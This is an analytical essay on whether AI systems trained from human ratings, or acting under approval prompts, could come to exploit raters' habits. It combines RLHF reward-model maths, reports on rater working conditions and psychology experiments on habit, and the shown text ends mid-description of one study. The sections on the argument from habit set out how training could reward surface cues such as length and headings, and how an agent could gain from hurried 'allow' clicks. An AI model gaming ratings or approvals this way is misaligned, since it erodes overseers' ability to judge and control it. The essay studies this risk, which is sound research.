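# Could AI systems exploit the habitual responses of the human raters who oversee them?

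## How people rate AI outputs, and why habit might matter

Human judgments shape much of the behaviour of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. People called raters compare, score and approve the models' outputs, and developers use those judgments to train the models or to decide what the models may do. Psychologists have long known that someone who repeats a response often enough in the same setting can start to give it automatically, without considering whether it still serves its purpose. If that happens to raters, their judgments could shift in a predictable direction, and training could push AI systems towards whatever triggers the automatic response.

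In an ordinary task, a rater might see a prompt asking whether someone on blood pressure tablets can take ibuprofen for a headache, followed by two answers. Answer A is four plain sentences and advises calling the pharmacist, because ibuprofen can weaken some of these drugs. Answer B is three times as long, with headings and bullet points, and says an occasional dose is harmless. A guideline asks the rater to judge correctness, conciseness and suitability, and a timer allows five minutes to pick an answer before moving to the next prompt. A careful rater would look up the interaction, which could take most of that time.

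The elements of this example come from real rating work. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, based on more than 50 interviews, describes a worker in India who spent about three days comparing pairs of answers from two models, and a British worker who applied the three criteria above. Five-minute limits recur in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 American data workers by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. An older instruction for people rating Google's Gemini, quoted by Android Authority, told them to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that in late 2024 Google began encouraging raters to judge the parts they did understand, so a rater who knows nothing about pharmacology still has to choose between the answers.

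### From a click to a trained model

The click produces a preference label, which records which of two outputs a rater judged better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses large numbers of these labels to change how a model behaves. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes three stages. Developers first take a model that has learned to continue text and train it on curated pairs of prompts and responses, so that it answers like an assistant.

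Raters then compare outputs, and the developers fit a second model, the reward model, to the resulting labels. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r, as a prediction of how highly raters would judge that answer. The labels themselves contain only choices, so the developers need a rule that links choices to numbers. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry formula:

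P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts any difference in score into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.50. If A scores 0.12 higher than B, then e^(−0.12) is about 0.887, and 1 / (1 + 0.887) is about 0.53, so the reward model predicts that raters will choose A 53 times in 100. A gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Adding ten points to every answer's score changes no prediction, because only the differences count.

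Training works backward from choices to scores, adjusting the reward model until the formula gives the raters' choices the highest possible probability. Each label raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score, a lot if the reward model had predicted the opposite choice and only slightly if it had predicted this one. The reward model must later score answers that no person has seen, so it has to rely on features of the text that chosen answers tended to have. These may include sound pharmacology and headings.

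The last stage is policy training. (In reinforcement learning a policy is the rule by which a system chooses what to do; here it is the language model itself.) The model writes answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty discourages the model from straying too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, the trained model gives an answer y with a probability proportional to

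π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/λ)

where π_ref(y) is the answer's probability before this stage and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ at 0.5, a one-point lead in reward multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by e², or about seven. No rater takes part in this stage. The reward model stands in for all of them, and it scores far more answers than they ever read.

Developers usually treat each label as a noisy sample of a fixed preference and assume that the noise averages out with enough labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that this fails if the rater's own condition shifts many judgments in the same direction. They suggest that emotional strain could do this, but only as a hypothesis, since direct evidence on preference raters is scarce. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic doubt, that some responses express no preference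 at all. Habit could also undermine the assumption. If raters judge their three-hundredth pair differently from their third, and all shift in the same direction, more labels will not remove the bias.

### Approval prompts

People also oversee AI systems by allowing or stopping their actions. An AI agent is a system that can act on a computer by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Many agents can pause before a consequential step and show an approval prompt, a request for a person to allow or refuse the action. For example, a programmer asks an agent to tidy up a project, and the agent proposes a command that would delete a folder. The programmer reads or skims the command and clicks "allow".

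Both kinds of judgment can be quick and repetitive. A preference label is one of thousands and affects the model only after training, whereas an approval takes effect at once and other raters can't offset it. If nearly all the agent's requests are harmless, approving them will nearly always be correct. The approver is often the agent's own user, who has no quota and isn't paid by the hour to click, so the reports on working conditions below apply mainly to people who produce labels.

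### What is known about the work

Large AI companies get much of their rating work done through contractors. Google has used GlobalLogic, a Hitachi-owned firm whose "generalist raters" long worked on search and whose "super raters" moved to AI products in 2023, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. Scale AI, whose customers include OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, owns the platform Outlier, where Nieman Lab found journalists writing test prompts and grading outputs. Elon Musk's xAI has kept a large team of "tutors" for its chatbot Grok. Stan (2026), in *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit*, describes a unit, called "the gulag" by some of its staff, where Meta drafted its own engineers to label data.

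Time pressure is the easiest condition to document. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 69 per cent of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those felt it was often too short for accurate work. A third skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason every week. Time allowances vary widely. A former Outlier worker recalled having five minutes to read, grade and comment on an essay-length text, while other Outlier projects allowed an hour or two. A worker at Telus, another contractor, had five minutes to check videos that could last three hours.

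Contractors do not publish how many items a rater completes in a day, but the time limits on tasks give a rough estimate. A rater who took the full time on five-minute tasks and never had to wait would judge 12 items an hour, or 96 in an eight-hour day and about 350 in 29 hours, the median paid week in the survey. Many raters will judge fewer, because two thirds of the respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks to appear.

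The survey has an obvious slant, because its organisers campaign for these workers and recruited through social media and worker networks, which probably drew in people with grievances. The respondents also include content writers and other data workers who may never compare two answers. The survey is good evidence that such conditions exist at contractors for the largest companies, but much weaker evidence of how common they are.

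Pay is relevant because raters can earn less per hour when they take longer to think. Respondents reported a median of $15 an hour. The Telus worker explained that ten minutes spent on a five-minute task earned five minutes' pay, so at the median rate, a rater who took twice the allotted time would earn $7.50 an hour. AlgorithmWatch describes similar incentives at Outlier, where an on-screen timer tracked the work. When a task overran, workers could abandon it and lose the pay or continue at a reduced rate. On some projects, they earned nothing if the task was still unfinished after the extra time.

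Advertised pay for specialists is much higher. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), a job board's running count, put the median advertised rate on 5 December 2026 at $50 an hour, across 3,262 rates on 49 platforms. The highest rates are far above that, judging by the title of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). But advertised rates leave out unpaid hours. The British worker at Outlier had spent 12 hours on unpaid training for every 36 hours of paid work, and several of his colleagues elsewhere put their real earnings between $4 and $7 an hour. Better pay may lead to more careful judgment, but only if the contract also allows time for it.

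Employers watch the work closely. Mercor, a contractor that has signed partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, requires time-tracking software on its workers' computers, and a spokeswoman said the company had caught some of them using AI to rate AI outputs, according to Futurism. The Daily Beast reported that xAI told its tutors to install a program that logs keystrokes and mouse movements and takes screenshots. xAI's internal system also records how long each task takes, according to People Matters. Close monitoring might keep raters attentive, but it might equally teach them to look busy and finish on time, particularly where they cannot tell what counts as good work. In the union's survey, 86 per cent of respondents called the metrics for staying in good standing somewhat or very unclear.

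The only evidence on tiredness is testimony. An Outlier worker in Portugal told AlgorithmWatch that some people stay up all night to catch tasks as they appear, and a worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online jobs, remembered starting at three in the morning. More than half of the union's respondents held at least one other job. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) also lists full-time employees who take on AI training after hours. Several workers described violent or abusive material as exhausting. None of this measures how tired a rater is by the hundredth comparison of the day, or whether tiredness affects the label.

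An argument from habit depends most on raters doing repetitive work, and reports conflict on whether they do. A worker on Google projects told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she spends her days only fact-checking, at five minutes a task, and feels "like a factory worker for knowledge". Respondents to that union survey had been with their current employer for a median of one year. A Mercor contractor on a Meta project, which included ranking the outputs of competing models, told Business Insider that the project had run for several months, with frequent pauses. But a GlobalLogic worker in the union survey, who had become skilled at evaluating one model's answers, had her assignment changed without warning and now does something different each day. Longreads excerpts a screenwriter's account of being hired and fired by four platforms on seven projects between February and April 2026. An American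 student in Germany got tasks from Outlier only once a week.

Whole workforces turn over as well. xAI dismissed at least 500 generalist annotators and began hiring specialists, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. Perrigo (2026) reports in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that the annotation firm is winding down. Longreads, summarizing Josh Dzieza's reporting for The Verge, quotes his view that a gig lasts only until machines can imitate the skill it requires.

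Still, raters who change contracts may end up doing much the same task. When Mercor scrapped the Meta project and offered its workers places on another, two of them told Business Insider that the work looked similar. A rater who moves between platforms may see the same layout on all of them, with a prompt and two answers to choose between. Finding out whether a habit formed on one project would carry over to the next requires evidence from psychology, not reports about employment.

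Most of the facts that would settle the matter are not public. Outlier's workers sign non-disclosure agreements and know many clients only by code names such as Cabbage Patch. Fortune (2025) reported on a complaint that raters on Google's AI had been silenced over pay; one of them said that GlobalLogic introduced a new policy on "social spaces" after he circulated a survey about working conditions. Even the size of the global workforce is uncertain. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the preference datasets open to researchers typically contain the prompt, the answers and the label, often a timestamp, and only sometimes an identifier for the rater. Time on task, breaks and workload are usually missing. Some employers, such as xAI, do log these things, so part of the evidence probably exists on company servers.

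### The argument from habit

Suppose the conditions are as bad as the workers quoted above describe. The worry about habit then takes five premises, of which the fifth is also the conclusion:

1. Rating work is repetitive, hurried and tiring.
2. Such conditions make judgment habitual, so that raters stop weighing each item against the purpose of the rating.
3. Habitual judgment follows surface cues: features such as length, confidence or formatting that can sway a rating without making the output better.
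4. Optimisation against ratings finds those cues.
5. Raters therefore become more exploitable as the work goes on.

A rater is exploitable if changes to an output can raise the rater's approval without improving the output. A habit, in the strict sense used here, is a response that a cue triggers because the person has repeated it in the past, and that persists even when the person no longer wants the outcome or the response no longer produces it.

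The first premise fits a generalist working on a long comparison project under a tight time limit, but it is a poor fit for a well-paid specialist who changes projects every two weeks. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of preference labels comes from each group, so the premise is best read as describing some rating work, perhaps a great deal of it.

A system can exploit raters' habits in this sense without intending to. Suppose hurried raters compare many pairs of answers to the ibuprofen question, and the answers in each pair are equally good except that one has headings. If the raters choose the version with headings 53 times in 100, a well-fitted reward model will score it 0.12 higher, and policy training will make headings more common. No part of that procedure needs to represent the raters or whether they are tired. An agent could similarly come to benefit from careless approvals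 if its developers rewarded finished tasks and some wordings of a request happened to get a faster "allow". A system might also learn to recognise the state its raters are in and act on that knowledge, but this is a stronger claim, and the five premises do not depend on it.

The argument that habit matters depends on raters changing over time. A rater who favours headings on the first morning is already exploitable, but repetition didn't cause that preference. The argument predicts that when two responses are equally good, the same rater will favour the one with headings more strongly in the last hundred items than in the first hundred. If the cause is habit in the strict sense, and not just haste, some of that preference should also persist after a new guideline instructs raters to ignore headings.

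## What makes a response a habit

A rater who keeps choosing longer answers after a guideline says not to favor length might be acting from habit. She might also disagree with the guideline or never have read it. Experimental psychologists faced a similar problem with rats around 1980. A rat that presses a lever hundreds of times looks much the same whether it is working for the food or pressing out of habit. To tell the difference, psychologists made the food unappealing and checked whether the rat still pressed. The strict definition of habit came from that test.

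### Rats, levers and unwanted food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one of two foods, sugar and grain pellets, and gave them the other free. The experimenters then took the lever away and made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods, until they refused it. For some rats this was the food they had worked for, and for others it was the free food. When the experimenters put the lever back, the rats that now refused the food they had worked for pressed the lever less than the others did.

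Pressing the lever produced no food during this final test. If it had, a rat could have stopped pressing simply because it found that the pellets were now unpleasant. Without pellets, it had to combine two things it had learned separately, that the lever brings sugar and that sugar is revolting. The rats with an aversion to the free food were a check that illness had not simply made the animals sluggish.

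Behaviour of this kind is goal-directed. In *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, Perez and Dickinson (2019) attribute it to a belief that the action causes an outcome and a desire for that outcome. Psychologists call the belief a response-outcome association. A habit depends instead on a stimulus-response association, in which the sight of the lever directly triggers the press. The pellets helped to build that association by rewarding earlier presses, but they are not part of it, so spoiling them does not weaken the press.

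Rats do reach this state if they train for long enough. In 1985, Dickinson doubted that the amount of training was the real cause. He thought the action becomes a habit because a heavily trained rat no longer experiences how changes in its pressing affect the supply of food.

Feeding schedules make the idea easier to see. On a ratio schedule, every press has the same chance of producing food. On an interval schedule, food becomes available only after some time has passed, however often the rat presses. Perez and Dickinson describe the two with simple formulas, where B is the rate of pressing and Y the rate at which food arrives:

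Ratio: Y = nB

Interval: Y = B / (tB + a)

Here n is the chance of food per press, t is the programmed interval and a is a constant that depends on the experiment. If n is 0.1, a rat that doubles its pressing from 10 to 20 a minute doubles its food from one pellet a minute to two. If t is one minute and a is 1, the same increase in pressing raises the food from 0.91 pellets a minute to 0.95, which a rat would hardly notice. Perez and Dickinson describe an experiment that matched the chance of food per press across the two schedules. Spoiling the food reduced pressing in rats trained on the ratio schedule but not in those trained on the interval schedule.

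Some rating work looks more like the interval schedule. A rater usually earns the same for choosing answer A or answer B, and most respondents to the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey could not tell how their employers judged their work. If Dickinson was right about rats, and the same holds for people, raters could form habits after fewer repetitions than we would expect from the raw counts. In another experiment, though, rats that chose between two levers, each producing a different food on an interval schedule, stayed goal-directed. Raters also choose between two options, but both bring the same pay, so it is hard to know which group of rats they resemble.

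### How to test for a habit

Adams and Dickinson's procedure is now called the outcome devaluation test. The experimenter makes a trained outcome unwanted and sees whether the response continues. Contingency degradation instead undermines the belief that the response produces the outcome, while leaving the desire for the outcome intact. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues explain in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making* that the experimenter stops making the outcome depend on the action. A hungry rat that now gets its pellets whether or not it presses has no reason to press, so if it keeps pressing, the behavior looks habitual. The equivalent for an approval prompt would be a programmer who sets the agent to run harmless commands without waiting, but still clicks "allow" on every one.

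The remapping test changes which response is correct. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes a version by Hardwick and colleagues in which people learned to press a different key for each of four pictures. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, and the other for about 40 trials. Two of the pictures then swapped keys, and everyone learned the new arrangement. The experimenters varied the time people had to respond, because a practised response may come to mind faster than the correct one. Pressing the old key when hurried, despite knowing the new rule, shows that the old link has survived, as it did in the heavily trained group.

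Devaluation and remapping tests do not measure quite the same thing. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, point out that a devaluation test asks people to think of an outcome and hold back a response, whereas remapping asks them to replace one response with another at speed. They also note that someone can fail a devaluation test either because the link from cue to response is very strong or because their goal-directed control is weak that day. A person with no habit might therefore appear to have one because they are tired.

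People can also fail a devaluation test because the outcome never lost its value for them. In several studies, volunteers ate a snack until they were full and then could earn more of it. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) observe in *The evaluation of devaluation* that some may have kept working because they wanted to take the food home. When the researchers made the devalued outcome cost money instead, far fewer people appeared to act from habit, and those who did were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. Anyone who tests a rater with a new guideline would have to confirm that the rater understood and accepted it.

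### Stored values, plans and repetition

Psychologists also describe the distinction in the language of reinforcement learning. In this use of the term, the learner is an animal or a person and the reward is whatever it receives, such as a pellet or a payment. A model-free learner keeps one number, Q, for each action in each situation and adjusts it after every attempt:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward just received and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.1, Q starts at 0 and every press earns a reward of 1. Q is 0.1 after one press, 0.19 after two and about 0.88 after twenty. If the food then becomes repulsive while the lever is out of reach, Q stays at 0.88, because it contains no information about what the reward was. Q falls only after the learner presses again and gets the repulsive food.

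A model-based learner keeps a map of what leads to what and works out the value of an action when it needs one:

V(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × current worth of the outcome

*Model-based algorithms shape automatic evaluative processing* (Melnikoff and Kurdi, 2025) gives the example of a driver who always takes Exit 1 because it leads to the cheapest petrol. When she learns that the station off Exit 2 is cheaper, her model-based evaluation switches to Exit 2 at once, but her model-free evaluation still favours Exit 1. Many researchers have therefore treated model-free learning as the mechanism of habit and model-based learning as that of goal-directed control.

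Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, in *Habits without Values*, dispute the first half of that pairing. A model-free learner still chooses actions for their expected reward, whereas a habit in the traditional sense needs no expectation of reward. In their model, an action grows stronger merely because the learner has taken it. *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* gives a simple version of such a rule, with a habit strength H for each option:

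Chosen option: H ← H + α(1 − H)

Other option: H ← H + α(0 − H)

The reward r no longer appears in the update. If both options start at 0.5 and α is 0.1, choosing the same option ten times in a row raises its strength to 0.83 and lowers the other's to 0.17, whether the choices were good or bad. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* traces this idea to Edward Thorndike, who proposed more than a century ago that people tend to repeat what they have done before regardless of reward.

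The two accounts lead to different predictions about raters. Suppose a rater earns a flat rate and chooses the longer answer in 70 of 100 pairs because it is better in those pairs. Both choices earn the same pay, so their Q values end up equal, and model-free learning from pay creates no preference for length. The H values, however, settle near 0.7 for the longer answer and 0.3 for the shorter one, so the rater already leans towards the longer answer when a pair comes up in which it is worse. If Miller and colleagues are right, careful and honest rating can build this habit without any reward for preferring length.

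A simulation in the chapter by Miller, Ludvig and colleagues shows how long a habitual preference could last. For 1,000 trials, action A is rewarded half the time and action B never is, and then the odds reverse. The goal-directed part of the model soon gives more weight to B. The habit part still gives more weight to A until the model has chosen B consistently for some time.

Evidence for learning by repetition has been growing. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets covering 594 people and found that a fast working-memory process combined with a slower, habit-like one best explained their choices. Neither process worked like standard reinforcement learning. Technology Networks' *Why do we keep doing things that don't feel rewarding* reports that neuroscientists at University College London have found a dopamine system that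 strengthens repeated actions whatever their outcome. None of this work involved raters, but it gives reason to take the value-free account seriously.

Rating also differs from these experiments because "choose the longer answer" does not correspond to a single key, as each picture does in the remapping test. The longer answer may appear on either side of the screen. Some evidence suggests that people can form habits of choosing a kind of thing. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, 2021) describes an experiment in which hungry people practised choosing carrots whenever a certain abstract image appeared. When they could later have M&Ms instead, the well-practised group stuck with carrots more often if the image was on the screen. An approval prompt is still a closer match for the laboratory experiments, because the same box calls for the same click each time.

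### Four raters who prefer the longer answer

Suppose four raters compare the same 300 pairs of answers. Experts have found the two answers equally good in 100 of the pairs, and each rater picks the longer answer in 80 of those 100. The four sets of labels are identical, so a reward model would learn the same thing from any of them, even though the raters had different reasons for their choices.

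Four raters may all choose the longer of two answers for different reasons. The first believes that longer answers help users more because they leave less out. The second is paid $1.25 a task. Reading both answers would take him five minutes and earn him $15 an hour, so he compares their lengths and glances at the first lines, which takes two minutes and earns him $37.50 an hour. Nobody has ever sent his work back. The third read closely all morning and is now too tired to notice much beyond the length of the text. The fourth chooses out of habit. She had good reasons for most of her early choices, but now seeing a long answer beside a short one is enough to make her choose the long one.

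Suppose the employer now tells all four that length no longer counts, then starts paying a bonus for agreeing with hidden expert ratings, and finally gives them a day off.

| Rater | Length no longer counts | Bonus for accuracy | A day off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | Stops favouring length if she accepts the guideline | No change until she learns that her belief is costing her money | No change |
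| Skimmer | May switch to another quick cue, such as headings | Starts reading the answers | No change |
| Tired | Means to comply, but lapses late in the day | May improve for a while | Improves |
| Habitual | Still favours length, mostly when hurried | Changes little unless she slows down enough to catch herself | No change |

The guideline alone can't show which rater is acting out of habit, because a believer who thinks it is mistaken may carry on as before, and so may a skimmer if nobody checks his work. A false belief can be especially misleading. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* reports that researchers using a standard laboratory task can mistake people who plan carefully but misunderstand the task for people who are partly model-free. The employer could ask the believer what she thinks the guideline requires and why she chose as she did, although a habitual rater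 might invent a reason.

The skimmer is satisficing, giving an answer that will pass instead of working out the best one. He knows what he is doing and why, and would stop if it no longer benefited him. This distinguishes satisficing from habit, though both produce quick, shallow judgments that follow surface cues. The believer's rule that longer means more complete is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that is right often enough to be useful. She can drop it when she learns that it fails.

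Inattention alone would not explain a preference for long answers, because someone who looks at neither answer should split the 100 equal pairs about evenly. Bias is harder to rule out, because a person who has always found long answers more convincing may keep favouring them whatever the guideline says. To distinguish habit from bias, the employer would need to give newcomers and veterans the same guideline and see whether the veterans have more trouble following it, since a habit grows with practice.

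Changing the screen would also help, because a habit depends on its cues. In a study that Wood describes, people who habitually ate popcorn at the cinema ate it there even when it was stale and they said they disliked it. In a darkened meeting room on campus, they ate less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh, like everyone else. A new layout should therefore weaken a habitual preference for longer responses, at least for a time, but have little effect on a rater who believes longer responses are better.

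Real raters will often be mixtures of these types, and one type can turn into another. In the value-free model, the habit strengthens with every choice, including choices made for money. A skimmer who has picked the longer answer 3,000 times to save time may still lean towards it after the bonus has given him a strong reason to read.

### Whether incentives reach a habit

If people act on habit regardless of the outcome, a bonus should improve the skimmer's work but barely change the habitual rater's. Wood reports a similar contrast on Facebook, where occasional posters posted more after receiving more likes and reactions, but frequent posters did not. However, likes are a weaker incentive than wages, and frequent posters may just have become used to them.

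The prediction also depends on whether a habit needs an active goal, which psychologists dispute. Wood, Asaf Mazar and David Neal argue that it does not. In their view, a goal may have started the behaviour, but once the habit exists, a familiar setting brings the response to mind directly. The psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Ewa Szumowska hold that all human action serves some goal. Their example is a professor who walks to the usual door of his building, although he knows that it is closed for renovation. Wood interprets this as a habit triggered by the campus paths. On Kruglanski and Szumowska's view, the professor still has the goal of using the old door, and it briefly takes precedence.

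The popcorn study shows why the argument is hard to settle. Neither hunger nor liking for the popcorn explained why habitual eaters finished the stale boxes. Jan De Houwer, another critic, suggested that they valued eating popcorn as part of going to the cinema. Wood replies that they would then have said they liked it more, and that a theory is impossible to refute if its defenders can always propose another hidden goal. The second complaint is fair, but it does not show that the hidden goals are absent, and an employer might well find one. For example, the habitual rater could be choosing long answers because she enjoys feeling thorough.

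Strong incentives may work in any case. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, reviewed experiments in which a cue prompts people towards an action associated with a reward. Weakly devaluing the reward, such as by letting people eat their fill, did not reduce the cue's effect, while a strong and complete devaluation substantially disrupted it. This fits the view that habits depend on motives, but it also fits Wood's view, because she accepts that people can override a habit if they have enough motivation and opportunity. On either view, a small bonus could fail where a large one succeeds. The best sign of habit would be a rater who wants the bonus and knows the rule, but still tends to favour longer responses on the items she answers fastest.

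### Fast judgments can still follow consequences

Melnikoff and Kurdi have evidence that not every fast, unreflective judgment is a habit. The second premise of the argument from habit comes close to implying the opposite when it moves from hurried conditions to habitual judgment. In three preregistered experiments with 2,572 people in total, Melnikoff and Kurdi tested whether automatic evaluations, the ones that come to mind unbidden, can take account of consequences that a person has worked out but never experienced.

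An earlier study by Kurdi and others had suggested that they cannot. In that study, people learned that choosing one invented social group led to a certain shape, which earned them points, while choosing the other led to a different shape, which lost them points. The experimenters then reversed what the shapes led to. Participants learned this, but their automatic preference for the first group did not change. Melnikoff and Kurdi repeated the procedure with 751 people, got the same result and found a likely reason. Participants had come to see the first group as morally better, and the reversal gave them no reason to revise that opinion.

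The second experiment, with 989 people, removed the social groups. Participants played a game in which they fed a machine either seeds or pinecones. One fuel made the machine dispense food and the other made it dispense water. Either food or water made a piglet grow, and the other made it shrink. For 20 trials, participants tried to make the piglet big. Some then learned that the next contest would reward the smallest piglet, and others learned that food and water had swapped effects. Neither group saw the seeds or pinecones again before the test, so they had to infer that the better fuel had changed.

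The test was the Implicit Association Test, a timed sorting task that measures which of two things people more readily pair with pleasant words. People who had learned of no change scored an average of 0.38 in favour of the original fuel. The average was 0.22 when the goal changed and 0.21 when the effects swapped. In the third experiment, 832 people saw a picture of a fuel for 75 milliseconds and then judged whether an abstract painting was pleasant. Without a change, the share of "pleasant" responses was 21 percentage points higher after pictures of the original fuel than after pictures of the other fuel. After either change, the gap was 3 points.

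A fast reaction can therefore reflect a change of plan that the person has never acted on. But 20 trials are far fewer than 3,000 comparisons, and the experiments measured liking rather than a practised response. More than half of the original preference also remained in the sorting task. Melnikoff and Kurdi do not establish how the updating happens. People may plan automatically, or they may mentally rehearse the new situation and adjust their stored values before the test.

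Long practice doesn't always produce a habit. In *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity*, Delamater trained rats on a sequence of actions for either 20 or 60 days. On an overall measure, both groups still adjusted their behavior when the reward lost its value. A rater who takes three seconds over each pair may be judging badly, but she isn't judging from habit if a new guideline changes her choices on the next item.

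## Whether repetition and time pressure bring out habits

The second premise of the argument from habit is that repetitive, hurried work makes judgment habitual. If that is true, people who have practised a response for longer should find it harder to drop when it stops being useful. Rats often behave this way. Psychologists have had much more trouble showing this in people, and most of their successes came when they looked at answers given within a second or so.

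### Practice without a deadline

Tricomi and colleagues (2009) published the first clear case of repetition bringing out habits in humans. Volunteers in a brain scanner saw abstract images, each paired with a key and a snack, and pressed the keys as often as they liked to earn the snacks. One group trained for one day and the other for three. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. As Vázquez-Millán and colleagues recount, the one-day group then pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group carried on as before.

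Other teams tried to repeat this and failed. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failures to induce habits, including two experiments with a task very like Tricomi's. Pool and colleagues ran a larger study at several sites. Gera and colleagues again tested people in a scanner, which could have mattered because scanning is stressful and stress may encourage habits. In both studies, people with more training adjusted to the loss of value about as much as people with less.

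Pool's and Gera's teams noticed, however, that most people in both groups had barely changed their pressing after the meal. They suggested that the task creates habits within a day, so further training adds little. If so, a rater could acquire a habit on her first shift. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues offered a simpler explanation, that many volunteers still wanted the snack.

Their version with money also tested the effect of practice. Of the 107 students, 55 trained for two blocks on a single day and 52 for twelve blocks over three days. Both groups cut back sharply on the prize that now cost them money. A statistical procedure that grouped students by how much they had adjusted put 24 of the briefly trained students in the less flexible cluster, but only 12 of the heavily trained ones. Practice seems to have made people less rigid, perhaps because they understood the game better and the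 new instruction confused them less.

The researchers also reanalysed the data from the two snack studies. People whose liking for the snack had fallen least tended to keep pressing for it. The correlations were weak (0.20 and 0.28), and pleasantness ratings are a rough measure, so leftover appetite probably explains some of the apparent habits but may not explain all. The same confusion could easily arise with approval prompts, because a programmer who keeps clicking "allow" after a warning may simply want the agent to finish the job.

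Contingency degradation avoids this problem, because the reward stays desirable and only the response stops helping. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, tried it in three preregistered experiments with 50, 57 and 147 students. During training, pressing a key had a 60 per cent chance of producing coins in any given second, and waiting produced nothing. Over three days, the students trained for 24 two-minute blocks with one shape on the screen and for six blocks with another. In the test, pressing still produced coins 60 per cent of the time, but waiting now produced them 90 per cent of the time:

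ΔP = P(coins | press) − P(coins | no press) = 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3

Anyone who kept pressing out of habit would lose by it. In the largest experiment, students pressed in 91 per cent of the available seconds during training, whichever shape they saw. In the test, they pressed in 40 per cent of the available seconds for the heavily practised shape and 38 per cent for the other. In all three experiments, the students who persisted tended to be those who still believed that pressing helped. In the first experiment, the results from each student's first test gave a hint that practice mattered, but the hint disappeared in the larger sample.

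Three days may be too short, and there is at least one contrary result. In the mobile phone game described in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, longer training did make people less sensitive to devaluation. Even there, the more engaged players were more likely to stay goal-directed, although they had trained more and won more rewards. Players chose how much to engage, so other differences between them could explain this. Still, it is a reason not to infer a rater's habits from the number of items she has completed.

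### Half a second to answer

Perhaps people in these experiments did form habits but suppressed them. Stress or a second task can weaken that control, but a deadline is easier to vary in small steps. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) varied the deadline in their remapping test, using the forced-response method. The participant hears four evenly spaced tones and has to press a key exactly on the fourth. A symbol that determines the correct key appears at an unpredictable moment before then. If it appears 400 milliseconds before the last tone, the participant has 400 milliseconds to prepare and cannot gain more by waiting. After many trials with different gaps, the experimenters can plot which response people have ready at each moment after the symbol appears.

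Twenty-two people took the test twice, with different symbols, once after four days of practice and once after very little. Without time pressure, four days of practice made no clear difference to how quickly people learned that two symbols had swapped keys. They took about 44 trials after long practice and 40 after brief practice.

The tones revealed a difference between long and brief practice. With less than about 300 milliseconds to respond, people could only guess. With roughly 300 to 600 milliseconds, they pressed the old key about 25 percentage points more often after long practice than after brief practice. With roughly 600 to 900 milliseconds, the gap shrank to 7 points. Even with around a second, people occasionally pressed the old key, and they did so more often after long practice.

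Hardwick and colleagues explained the pattern with a race between two responses. The old response becomes ready at time T_A and the correct one at a later time T_B, and both times vary from trial to trial. Leaving guesses aside, a person who has to answer at time t presses the old key if the old response is ready and the correct one is not:

P(old key at time t) = P(T_A < t) × P(T_B > t)

Suppose the old response takes 350 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 50, and the correct one takes 500, with a standard deviation of 100. The chance of pressing the old key is then about 0.16 at 300 milliseconds, 0.72 at 425 and 0.001 at 800. It is lower at 800 milliseconds than at 425 because the correct response has nearly always replaced the old one by then, not because the habit has weakened.

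Another 14 people practised for 20 days, or 20,000 trials. Under the deadline they pressed the old key more often than the four-day group, and in the model most of the increase comes from faster preparation of the old response. Their behaviour without a deadline is more relevant to raters. Told not to worry about time, they needed 76 trials to learn the swapped keys and made more old-key errors than people with less practice. The errors were also faster. Hardwick and colleagues think these people had become used to answering quickly and kept doing so. Enough repetition might therefore make people hurry even when nobody is timing them.

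### The same training, two different tests

A deadline might also make the devaluation test more sensitive, since earlier versions usually gave people plenty of time to think. Rafei and colleagues trained two groups, of 29 and 28 people, on the same game for six sessions of 240 trials each. Players helped a character called Sam respond to four organisations, shown as coloured buildings, by phoning or cycling to them. A correct response earned points and a picture of either faces or a landscape, because Sam liked meeting people and being in nature. Both groups were right on more than 96 per cent of trials.

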